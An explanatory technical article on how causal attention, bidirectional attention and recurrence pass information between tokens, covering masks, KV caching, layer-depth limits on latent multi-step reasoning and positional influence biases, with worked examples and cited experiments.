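# How causal attention, recurrence and bidirectional attention move information between tokens, and how this affects model behaviour

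## Tokens, layers and three ways of passing information between positions

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely pieces of text are, given other text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has a numbered position in the sequence. What a token means usually depends on its neighbours. In "The bass swam away", the word "swam" shows that "bass" is a fish and not an instrument, so a model has to pass information between positions to interpret "bass" correctly. Current models do this in three ways: causal attention, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions; bidirectional attention, in which every position receives information from every other; and recurrence, in which the model carries a memory of fixed size from one token to the next. The method limits what a model can represent at each position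 and affects practical matters, such as whether a question works better before or after the passage it concerns.

### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per position, called the hidden state, so each position has a column of hidden states, one per layer. The original translation model had six layers for reading the source text and vectors of 512 numbers. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, released in April 2026, has 64 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

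A layer does two things. Its attention step gathers information from other positions, and its feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Attention is thus the only step in a transformer layer that moves anything between positions. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Leaving out the rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range, layer $l$ computes for position $i$:

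$$u_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + \text{Attention}_i\big(h^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = u_i + \text{FeedForward}(u_i)$$

So the column above "bass" starts as a general-purpose vector for that word and accumulates additions on the way up.

The attention step is a weighted average. From each hidden state the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ sets how much weight $j$ receives, and the value at $j$ is the content that $i$ then takes in:

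$$\text{Attention}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} + m_{ij}\right)}{\sum_{r} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{r}/\sqrt{d_k} + m_{ir}\right)}$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector, stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The mask $m_{ij}$ is zero where position $i$ may read position $j$ and minus infinity where it may not. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden position gets no weight.

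Suppose that for "bass" the scaled scores against the four words of the example are 0, 1, 2 and 0. Without a mask, "swam" receives about 61% of the weight and "bass" itself about 22%. A causal mask rules out "swam" and "away", and the softmax then spreads the full weight over what remains: 27% on "The" and 73% on "bass". The model has lost the clue, and nothing in the resulting average marks the loss. (A real layer runs several such averages side by side, called heads, with different learned matrices. The 2017 model had eight.)

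A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so Vaswani and colleagues had to supply information about position separately. They added a position-dependent pattern to each token's vector before the first layer. Many later models instead use position numbers when comparing queries and keys. This makes it possible to process tokens in one order while numbering them in another.

### Three masks and a recurrent update

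One rule produces all three masks. Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, let position $i$ read position $j$ exactly when $j \le \max(i, b)$, where $b$ is the length of an opening stretch whose tokens all read one another. Setting $b$ to zero gives the causal mask, and setting it to the length of the text gives the bidirectional one. Anything in between is a prefix mask, typically bidirectional over the prompt and causal over the text that the model generates. For the four-word example, with the first three words as the prompt, the positions that each word can read are:

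| Reading position | Causal ($b = 0$) | Prefix ($b = 3$) | Bidirectional ($b = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 bass | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 swam | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 away | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The last row is the same in all three masks. But the masks produce different hidden states for the earlier words, so the last word receives different information from them.

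A recurrent layer has no table of this kind. It keeps a recurrent state $s$ and updates it once per token:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$ and $f$ is a learned function, which in many designs includes gates that control how much of the old memory to keep. At "bass" the layer combines the new word with what it kept of "The". At "swam" it combines the new word with what it kept of the first two words, and so on. The memory stays the same size at every position.

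These definitions fix which inputs the hidden state at position $i$ can depend on:

- Under causal attention, tokens 1 to $i$. Stacking more layers does not widen the range, because every state a position reads has the same restriction.
- Under bidirectional attention, the whole text.
- Under a prefix mask, the whole prefix for positions inside it, and tokens 1 to $i$ for positions after it.
- Under recurrence, tokens 1 to $i$, with everything before $i$ arriving through $s_{i-1}$.

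Causal attention and recurrence therefore give each position access to the same inputs, but they pass information between positions differently. In an attention layer, position 1,000 can read position 1 directly, whereas in a recurrent layer, information from the first token must persist through 999 updates. Vaswani and colleagues made this short path one of their main arguments for attention. However, attention compares every pair of positions, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrent layer's computation grows in proportion to the length.

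### The model families

Decoder-only models use causal attention throughout. Granite 4.1 30B, for example, has causal attention in all 64 layers. Encoder-only models use bidirectional attention and are mostly used for classification and search, where the full text is available from the start. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained encoder-only models called the Ettin encoders at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters.

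An encoder-decoder usually combines a bidirectional encoder with a causal decoder. In T5Gemma 2, a Google DeepMind model family (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, *T5Gemma 2*, 2025), all input tokens can attend to each other, and each output position attends to the encoder's final hidden states and the output so far. The name "encoder-decoder" does not guarantee this masking, since Raschka's catalogue also lists a 552-billion-parameter "causal encoder-decoder" from September 2026.

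Recurrent models replace attention with the kind of update described above. The best-known current design is Mamba. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) discusses it among the state-space alternatives to attention, which are one branch of the recurrent family. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers of "Kimi Delta Attention", which are recurrent despite the name and keep a fixed-size memory, and 24 layers of actual attention.

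Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in placeholders over several passes, usually with bidirectional attention. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes iLLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that was trained from scratch.

### Mask, training objective and order of generation

The terms "autoregressive" and "bidirectional" each cover three properties of a model: which positions can receive information from which others, what the model learned to predict, and the order in which it generates tokens. People often treat these as a single property.

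The usual objective for a decoder-only model is next-token prediction. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

which penalises the model whenever it gave the actual next token a low probability. Causal attention suits this objective for a reason that Sebastian Raschka illustrates with the sequence "the cat sat". During training the whole text is in memory. If the hidden state at "cat" could draw on "sat", the model could copy the answer it is supposed to predict, and the shortcut would vanish at generation time, when no next token exists yet. With the mask in place, every position yields an honest prediction from its own prefix, all in one pass.

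The alternative is masked-token prediction, the objective behind *BERT* (2018), an early and very widely used encoder. Training replaces some tokens with a placeholder and asks for the originals. (The placeholder is usually called a "mask token", which has nothing to do with the attention mask.) In the form that Nie and colleagues use,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{replaced}} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

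where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with its placeholders and $\gamma$ is the probability of replacing any given token. The factor $1/\gamma$ compensates for the varying number of placeholders. Nie and colleagues draw $\gamma$ afresh between 0 and 1 for each training text, so the model also practises on texts that are almost entirely blank, which is where generation begins. Encoders normally keep the rate constant. For Ettin it was 30% during most of training and 15% in the last phase.

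A model can predict masked tokens without bidirectional attention. Artetxe and colleagues distinguish *bidirectional context*, where the prediction of a token uses text on both sides of it, from *bidirectional attention*, where all the tokens in a block can attend to each other. BERT has both and the GPT models have neither. A model with a prefix mask and next-token prediction has only bidirectional attention, since its prompt tokens attend to each other but it predicts each token from earlier text alone. CM3, a model from 2022, has only bidirectional context.

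That last combination is possible if the placeholders are moved to the end of the sequence but keep their original position numbers. *WeDLM* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to diffusion-style generation. In the example with "bass" and "swam" blanked out, the model processes the tokens in the order The (1), away (4), blank (2), blank (3), under an ordinary causal mask. Both blanks can now read "The" and "away", so each prediction has evidence from its left and its right. Unlike in full bidirectional attention, blank 2 cannot read blank 3, and "The" cannot read "away", so the visible words keep one-sided hidden states. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that the arrangement suffices for the task, not that it is equivalent to a bidirectional model. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 77.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 75.1 for Qwen3-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned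 version of the model they started from. Their model also had 110 billion tokens of further training, so the comparison shows that the arrangement works but does not establish that it is better.

Models with bidirectional attention can also be trained on next-token prediction, as Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) did in *ENTP*. To prevent the model from copying the next token from its input, they give it only the text up to the current token and recompute every hidden state for each new token. With one layer, the result is the same as with causal attention, because the final position reads the same inputs under either mask. They proved that with two or more layers, each type can compute functions that the other type cannot compute at the same size. Producing $n$ tokens takes work proportional to $n^3$, compared with $n^2$ for a causal model, which can store and reuse its earlier keys and values.

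The order in which a model writes tokens is a further choice, and it can be partly changed even after training. iLLaDA adds blocks from left to right, but fills the placeholders within each block in an order based on its confidence. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes a model that refines 256 tokens at once but can also write one token at a time, with only a minor loss of quality.

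Weller and colleagues trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe, which removes many confounding factors. But the two models in each pair still differ in both mask and objective, so a gap between them can't be attributed to either one alone. The comparison in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation, because the diffusion model not only lacks the causal mask but also has a different objective, a different generation order and an extra input indicating how much of the text is blanked out. Artetxe and colleagues isolated the mask in one comparison by training two sets of models on masked-token prediction alone, one with causal attention and one with bidirectional attention. The causal models correctly restored 69.6% of missing tokens at 125 million parameters and 73.4% at 355 million, while the bidirectional models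 restored 71.0% and 75.1%. On this task, changing only the mask therefore made a difference of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Three senses in which order can matter

"Order" is as slippery a word as "bidirectional", and three different problems go by it.

A user can put a passage before the question about it (context-first) or after it (question-first). Under a causal mask, the hidden states of the passage can reflect the question only if the question comes first. Under a bidirectional mask, they can reflect it in either order, although the position numbers still differ and a model may have learned to treat the two orders differently.

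Another concerns operations whose result depends on their order. Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping the first and second cups, then the second and third, leaves the ball under the third cup, but making the same swaps in reverse order leaves it under the second. A model can fail at this task even when the final token position has access to every word of the instructions, because the model also has to carry out the steps.

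The remaining sense is the direction in which a model learned a fact. Training text may always give a person's name before the description, while a user supplies the description and wants the name. Because the training sentence isn't in the prompt, no attention mask over the prompt can make it available. The model has to rely on its parameters, which depend on the mask, objective and data used in training.

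## Causal attention: what each position can read, and from which layer

In a causal transformer, position $i$ at layer $l+1$ reads the outputs of layer $l$ at positions 1 to $i$. The causal mask blocks later positions, so later text never changes the hidden state of an earlier token. Each layer reads only the outputs of the layer below it, so a result that forms in a deep layer can't reach the shallow layers of the tokens that follow.

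### Three tokens and two layers

Take "The bass swam" in a model with two layers, and write $h_i^{(0)}$ for the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$. The connections are:

| State | States it reads | Words it can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1^{(1)}$ | $h_1^{(0)}$ | The |
| $h_2^{(1)}$ | $h_1^{(0)}, h_2^{(0)}$ | The bass |
| $h_3^{(1)}$ | $h_1^{(0)}, h_2^{(0)}, h_3^{(0)}$ | The bass swam |
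| $h_1^{(2)}$ | $h_1^{(1)}$ | The |
| $h_2^{(2)}$ | $h_1^{(1)}, h_2^{(1)}$ | The bass |
| $h_3^{(2)}$ | $h_1^{(1)}, h_2^{(1)}, h_3^{(1)}$ | The bass swam |

Layer 1 at position 3 reads the input vector of "bass" and can combine it with "swam" into something like "a fish, swimming". The column above "bass" can't contain this information, because its layer-2 state reads only $h_1^{(1)}$ and $h_2^{(1)}$, and neither depends on "swam". Later positions must therefore get the information about which kind of bass this was from the column above "swam".

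Now suppose the model first computes a result at position 2 in layer 2, so that $h_2^{(2)}$ contains it and $h_2^{(1)}$ does not. The mask lets position 3 read position 2, but the two layers at position 3 read $h_2^{(0)}$ and $h_2^{(1)}$, so neither can read the result. A third layer could read it. In general, if a result first appears at layer $k$ of an $L$-layer model, later positions have $L-k$ layers in which to use it.

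### Earlier states never change

Adding "away" to the sentence creates a fourth column, and every new connection leads into that column, so the first three columns don't change. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) proves the general case by induction over the layers. The vector that enters the first layer depends only on the token and its position number, so text added at the end can't affect it. If the states of the first $T$ positions are the same at layer $l$ with and without the added text, then layer $l+1$ applies the same weights to the same inputs and produces the same states. The proof fails for bidirectional attention at the first layer, because position 1 reads the new token there.

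Pustovit also tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require facts from two passages. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200. Each model answered its questions twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once with keys and values stored from an earlier run over the passages alone. All 700 pairs of answers matched byte for byte.

A causal model can't revise its representation of a word after reading later words. In "The old man the boat", most people first take "old man" to be a person and have to revise that reading when they reach the end. A causal transformer can store the revision only in the columns of later words. The columns above "old" and "man" keep the interpretation computed from the words up to that point, and any later token that reads those columns gets the unrevised version.

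### What frozen states make possible

Because earlier states never change, a model that generates text can store the keys and values of every position in a KV cache and reuse them. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a tutorial on the mathematics of transformers, describes the procedure. For each new token, a layer computes one query, one key and one value. It adds the key and value to the cache, compares the query with all the stored keys to get one new row of attention weights, and uses that row to average the stored values. It doesn't need to store earlier queries, because their outputs are final. The memory the cache uses grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

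The same store can serve several requests. OpenAI's API reuses earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, and *Prompt cache diagnostics* helps developers find out why an expected reuse failed. The shared opening has to match exactly and, for GPT-5.6 and later models, be at least 1,024 tokens long. Changing a word can alter the state of every token after it, but the states before it remain valid. Developers therefore save the most by putting fixed instructions and documents first and the variable part, such as a question, last, even though the documents' states then can't reflect the question.

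*KV-LTM* (2026) distinguishes reusing an unmodified opening from merging or repositioning stored segments, which only approximates a fresh run. In one test by Pustovit, joining two separately built caches gave 78.0% accuracy on 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 84.0% for one run over the whole text. Building the second cache as a continuation of the first brought accuracy back to 84.5%. Pustovit attributes the drop to the position numbers, which start from zero in both caches. But in the joined version, the second cache was also computed without access to the first passage, so the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes.

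The same rule speeds up training. All the tokens of a training text are known in advance, and every state at layer $l+1$ depends only on states at layer $l$, so the computer can process layer 1 for all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. A 1,000-token text takes 64 sequential rounds in a 64-layer model. If the first layer at each position had to wait for the top layer at the previous position, it would take 64,000.

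In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a model generating one token at a time finishes the top layers of all earlier tokens before it starts on the next. The lower layers could then read those results from memory, but the model hasn't learned to use them because parallel training never made them available.

### The written token as the way back down

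One route does lead from the top of the stack to the bottom. When a model generates text, its top layer determines the next token, and that token then enters the first layer of the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two routes between positions as

$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{(l)} \to h_j^{(l+1)} \quad (i \le j)$$

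$$\text{written token:}\quad h_i^{(L)} \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^{(0)}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token and $x_{i+1}$ is the token it picks. Choosing one token from a vocabulary $V$ conveys at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits, which is about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, so the ratio overstates the loss, but the difference is still very large.

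Ordinary text also rarely approaches the 17-bit limit. Suppose the top layer at "swam" has a detailed representation of a fish in a river, and the model writes "away". The first layer at the next position then receives the word "away", which fits a duck as well as a fish. If the model had written "upstream", the word would have conveyed a little more of the interpretation.

A model can't use this route while it reads a prompt, because the user has already chosen the tokens. If it must then answer with a single word, it has to compute the answer in one pass through the layers. A model that writes out intermediate results can start a new pass with each token, which is one reason written reasoning helps.

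### The argument that evolving information runs out of layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) bases a general objection to the transformer on this rule. Many tasks require a model to keep a description of a situation up to date, such as where a character is, what a variable equals, or which hypotheses remain open. If $s_t$, the description after $t$ tokens, depends on the previous description and the new token $x_t$, then $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. If $s_1$ forms in layer 1, the next position can't combine it with new input before layer 2, so $s_2$ forms in layer 2 at the earliest, $s_3$ in layer 3, and so on. A 64-layer model that works this way can make at most 64 updates, and fewer if one update takes several layers.

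Lower layers can't read a representation that forms in a higher layer, so errors can arise long before the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues give an example from a 2025 conversation with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user wrote that Fred took a day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank, and asked whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model answered with advice about fishing at a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred was likely to find an ATM at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. In their account, the river interpretation forms only in a deep layer at the "bank" token, for instance the sixth. The first five layers of every later token therefore still read "bank" as ambiguous, and in those layers its association with "ATM" dominates.

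This conversation is flawed evidence for the depth argument, though. Before the second question, the model had already written the right interpretation, "river bank", in its own reply, and all later positions could read those words from the first layer up. The model still got the answer wrong, so a result available only in the upper layers can't fully explain the error.

### Experiments that move a late result to an earlier layer

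A cleaner test doesn't have the model write out a reply. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma-2-9B a short text that mentioned a fishing rod and then a bank. They asked in one run whether the bank was a geographical feature, and in another whether it was a financial institution. An item counted as correct only if the model got both answers right, so guessing would score 25%. In similar items, the text renamed a country's capital or identified the holder of a profession as a man or a woman. Adding up to five unrelated sentences to the prompt sharply lowered accuracy on all three sets.

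They explain this as a race between two processes that run through the layers in parallel. The representation at "bank" incorporates information about the fishing rod while the question tokens read from "bank" and compute an answer. If the question tokens read from "bank" at too early a layer, its representation is still ambiguous.

Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the fishing-rod sentence in five layers at a time to find out when the question tokens stop reading it. Blocking lowered accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers, and from about layer 20 the answer could already be read from the final token's state. They then copied the state of "bank" from a later layer into an earlier one of the same prompt, and accuracy rose on all three sets. The copied state passes through some layers a second time, so the gain might have come from the extra processing. To check this,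 they repeated the experiment with the copied state held fixed until the layer it came from, and the gain was about the same. Replacing the copied state with random noise helped only slightly. These results are good evidence that timing matters. They don't show how many errors it causes in ordinary use, because the search tried many layer combinations for each item and counted a success if any of them worked. In some of the failures, the ambiguous word also never reached the right interpretation at any layer, so timing can't explain those.

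Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, had earlier found a similar pattern in questions that combine two remembered facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. They inserted hidden states into a second prompt that led the model to describe what each state contained. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first became readable at the end of the song title, at layer 8 on average, and the final answer at the last token, around layer 17. This order creates a problem specific to remembered facts, because a model stores them in the weights of particular layers. If the layers that store whom Lennon married come before the point where "Lennon" appears, the model can't use them.

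Biran and colleagues therefore took questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly about each fact separately. They copied a state from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same position and let the computation continue. Some pair of layers produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of these failures, depending on the model and on which token's state they copied. As in the experiment with "bank", they tried every pair and checked the answers afterwards, so these percentages are upper bounds. The researchers present the procedure as a way to analyse failures, not as a practical repair. Their timing measurements give the explanation mixed support. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later in failures than in successes (at layer 11.9 on average, compared with 8.9, in LLaMA 3 8B), but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

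In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) inserted the same information at different layers. The prompts described a person's country without naming it and asked, for example, for its head of state. Shi replaced the hidden state at the end of the description with the model's own hidden state for the correct country. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, or 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% that the models reached when the question named the country. The same replacement failed in late layers, although it still supplied the right information, so the information's late arrival is enough to explain the failure.

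### How much the depth limit restricts models

The limit applies to steps that have to happen one after another, and many tasks that look sequential need fewer steps than they seem to. Mozer and colleagues give the example of parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Updating a running answer takes one step per bit. A transformer can instead combine neighbouring bits in the first layer, pairs in the second and groups of four in the third. For the string 1011, the first layer finds that 10 is odd and 11 is even, and the second layer combines these into "odd". A string of 1,024 bits needs ten layers in this way. More generally, if one function $g$ that a single layer can compute gives

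$$s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

directly, the chain of intermediate descriptions is unnecessary. Models can also split a description into parts, for instance by tracking two characters' locations separately, or skip the updating and look up the relevant sentence when they need it. The existence of such a solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and for updates whose order matters the required number of layers still grows with the logarithm of their number.

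Mozer and colleagues also note that newer, more powerful models are much less prone to the "bank" error, but maintain that it exposes a basic limitation of the design. These claims can both be true. The model's connections make a result from layer 30 unavailable to layer 10 of the next token, but a better model may have learned in training to tell a river bank from a financial one in only five layers, so it doesn't need to wait until layer 30.

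Progress on remembered facts supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions the figures were 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance. (Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have slipped through.) Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-step questions when the question was followed by meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, and 46% without it. Filler in the prompt adds positions but no layers, so at least some of the failures without filler weren't caused by a shortage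 of layers.

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested the same DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on two-step questions with the facts either stated in the prompt or recalled from training, with reasoning switched off. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among decoys, the models combined them correctly every time. When the models had to recall the facts, they succeeded only 37–64% of the time, although they could recall each fact individually. Both versions have two steps and use the same stack, so the number of layers can't be what limits accuracy on recalled facts. Biran and colleagues' explanation fits better: attention can fetch a fact from the prompt at many different layers, while a recalled fact is available only at the layers whose weights hold it. Accuracy fell on longer chains even when the prompt stated every fact. Kimi's dropped from 99%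 at three steps to 29% at six, which is far fewer steps than a large model has layers.

Smaller models can fail at two-step reasoning even with all the facts in view. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series of controlled training experiments, tested models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Each model read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then had to complete a birth year that followed from two of the sentences. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best models reached about 50% and most stayed near chance, though all of them scored at least 99% when one sentence was enough. Two steps fit easily into models of this size, so training had not yet produced something the task required.

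There is also evidence against one fact per stage. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On average, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2, at the last token, while the first intermediate answer was first readable at layer 5.6, at the subject of the question. They propose that shallow layers recall a range of associated candidates and deeper layers select among them. This is compatible with the dependency rule, because an answer recalled by association doesn't depend on the intermediate answers. But it means that a correct answer is weak evidence that the model went through the steps. They found no such inversion with two-step questions, so their results don't contradict the order that Biran and colleagues observed.

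### Word order from the mask alone

The layer-by-layer rule also lets causal transformers distinguish word orders without the position numbers that other transformers need. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) compares the sequences "a b c" and "b a c" in a model without position information. In the first layer, the last position averages the same three vectors in both cases, so a one-layer model produces the same output at that position for both sequences.

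A second layer can. Let the tokens have the values $a = 6$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0$, let every position give equal weight to everything it reads, and leave out the rest of the layer. The averages are then:

| Sequence | After layer 1, positions 1 to 3 | After layer 2, position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a b c | 6, 3, 2 | 3.67 |
| b a c | 0, 3, 2 | 1.67 |

After layer 1, the last position holds 2 in both rows. But the first position has read only itself, so it holds 6 in one row and 0 in the other, and the second layer passes this difference to the last position. Without a mask, all positions read the same set at every layer, so each token ends up with the same vector regardless of its position. Bidirectional models therefore need explicit position information, however many layers they have.

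Irie traces the finding to 2019 experiments in which causal models with 12, 24 and 42 layers worked well without position numbers. In those models, the first layer attended mainly to the current token and the second spread its attention evenly over the context, much as in the example. Later experiments by other groups found that models did slightly worse without position numbers, and Irie agrees that adding position information, especially about relative distance, often improves a model in practice. In the worked example, "a" also raises the final average more when it comes first, because every later position has read it.

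## How much influence each position has on the output

In a causal model, a token at the start of a text has more routes to the output than a token in the middle, because every later position can read it and pass it on. Path counting measures this advantage. It takes every route from an input token to the final position, multiplies the attention weights along the route, and adds up the results. The simplest case is a model without preferences, in which position $i$ gives equal weight to itself and to each earlier position:

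$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{i}\ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad M_{ij} = 0\ \text{ for } j > i$$

An untrained transformer comes close to this, since its queries and keys are random and all the scores end up near zero.

### Four tokens and two layers

In a single layer, the last of four positions gives each token a weight of 1/4. In a two-layer model it averages four first-layer outputs, and token 1 contributes to all of them. It makes up the whole of the output at position 1, half of the one at position 2, a third at position 3 and a quarter at position 4. Its total weight is therefore

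$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{25}{48}$$

Token 4 contributes only to the output at position 4, so its weight is 1/4 × 1/4, or 3/48. In general, the weights after $H$ layers are the last row of the matrix $M^H$.

Residual connections change the result. If the incoming vector and the attention output each make up half of what a layer passes on, the layer applies $\frac{1}{2}I + \frac{1}{2}M$, where the identity matrix $I$ copies every position unchanged. Token 4 then has a route that skips attention in both layers, and this route alone contributes a weight of 0.25.

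| Weight at the last position on | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 25/48 (0.52) | 13/48 (0.27) | 7/48 (0.15) | 3/48 (0.06) |
| Attention and residual, half each | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

Residual connections can give both ends of the text more weight than the middle, producing a U shape, but the U shape disappears in a deeper model with the same half-and-half mix. After ten layers, token 1 has 87% of the weight and token 4 has 1%. Without residual connections, token 1 would have 99.7%.

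### Why influence doesn't all go to the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this drift towards the first token also occurs when attention isn't uniform. They considered attention without residual connections and assumed that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds. The softmax then gives every readable position at least some minimum weight $\epsilon$ in every layer. For token $j$, the $j-1$ earlier positions together take at least $(j-1)\epsilon$ of the weight, and none of them can contain anything about token $j$. After $t$ layers, the weight on token $j$ is therefore at most

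$$C\,\big(1-(j-1)\epsilon\big)^t$$

for some constant $C$. This shrinks towards zero for every token except the first. Letting each position read only a fixed number of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Under a prefix mask, the weight drifts to the whole prefix, and each of its tokens keeps a share.

Position information can pull the other way. One method, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that a token $x$ positions back then has a total weight proportional to

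$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts paths and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Their product peaks at about $x = t/(e^m-1)$, so extra layers move the peak further back and a stronger penalty moves it closer. With $m = 0.8$ and ten layers, the peak is about eight tokens back. Rotary encodings, which most current models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and have a similar but much weaker effect. In small attention-only networks that Wu and colleagues trained on data with no position bias, extra layers always strengthened the preference for early items, whichever position method the network used.

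Large trained models don't put nearly all their influence on the first token, however deep they are. Wu and colleagues left this gap between theory and observation as an open problem, and Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, addressed it by adding residual connections to the calculation. Their layer $t$ applies

$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

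where $A^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights and $\lambda_t$ is the relative strength of the attention output. They proved that a smaller $\lambda_t$ shifts weight towards recent tokens. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the outcome depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of their weight. If it is infinite, as it is for any fixed mix, the first token ends up with everything. This is why the half-and-half example loses its U shape.

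Herasimchyk and colleagues measured $\lambda_t$ in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how influence would vary with position. They then compared these predictions with how much a tiny change in each input vector changed the model's output. They defined the error as the average distance that the predicted influence would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections, 0.60 when it fixed their strength at one half, and 0.09 when it used the measured strengths. They also scaled the attention outputs up or down by 20% in six of the models. The influence of early and late tokens moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, although four of the shifts were too small to be statistically clear. This is strong evidence that the balance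 between attention and residual connections shapes influence in trained models.

### The U shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objected that an explanation using strengths measured in trained models can't separate the architecture from what training added. (The objection concerns the first version of the theory, from February 2026. Chowdhury's own paper followed in March.) Chowdhury instead started from the uniform weights $1/i$ of an untrained model. For a long text, let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the length. With $H$ layers of attention and no residual connections, the influence per unit of length is

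$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, influence is spread evenly, so the first tenth of the text has 10% of it. That share rises to 33% with two layers, 60% with three and 80% with four. If a residual connection makes up $1-\alpha$ of each layer's output, it adds a spike of weight $(1-\alpha)^H$ at the last token after $H$ layers. It also adds routes that use attention in some layers and skip it in others. For a fixed $\alpha$, the spike shrinks with every added layer, as Herasimchyk and colleagues point out. With $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$ and 24 layers, it is about 0.00000006, though Chowdhury treats it as a large, stable contribution.

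Chowdhury then filled Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and measured the influence of each of 2,048 tokens. The profile was U-shaped, and its rank correlation with the formula was 0.99. Removing the rotary encodings made almost no difference, as expected before training, because rotating a random vector produces another random vector. So the U shape can't come from rotary encodings alone, and it doesn't need training.

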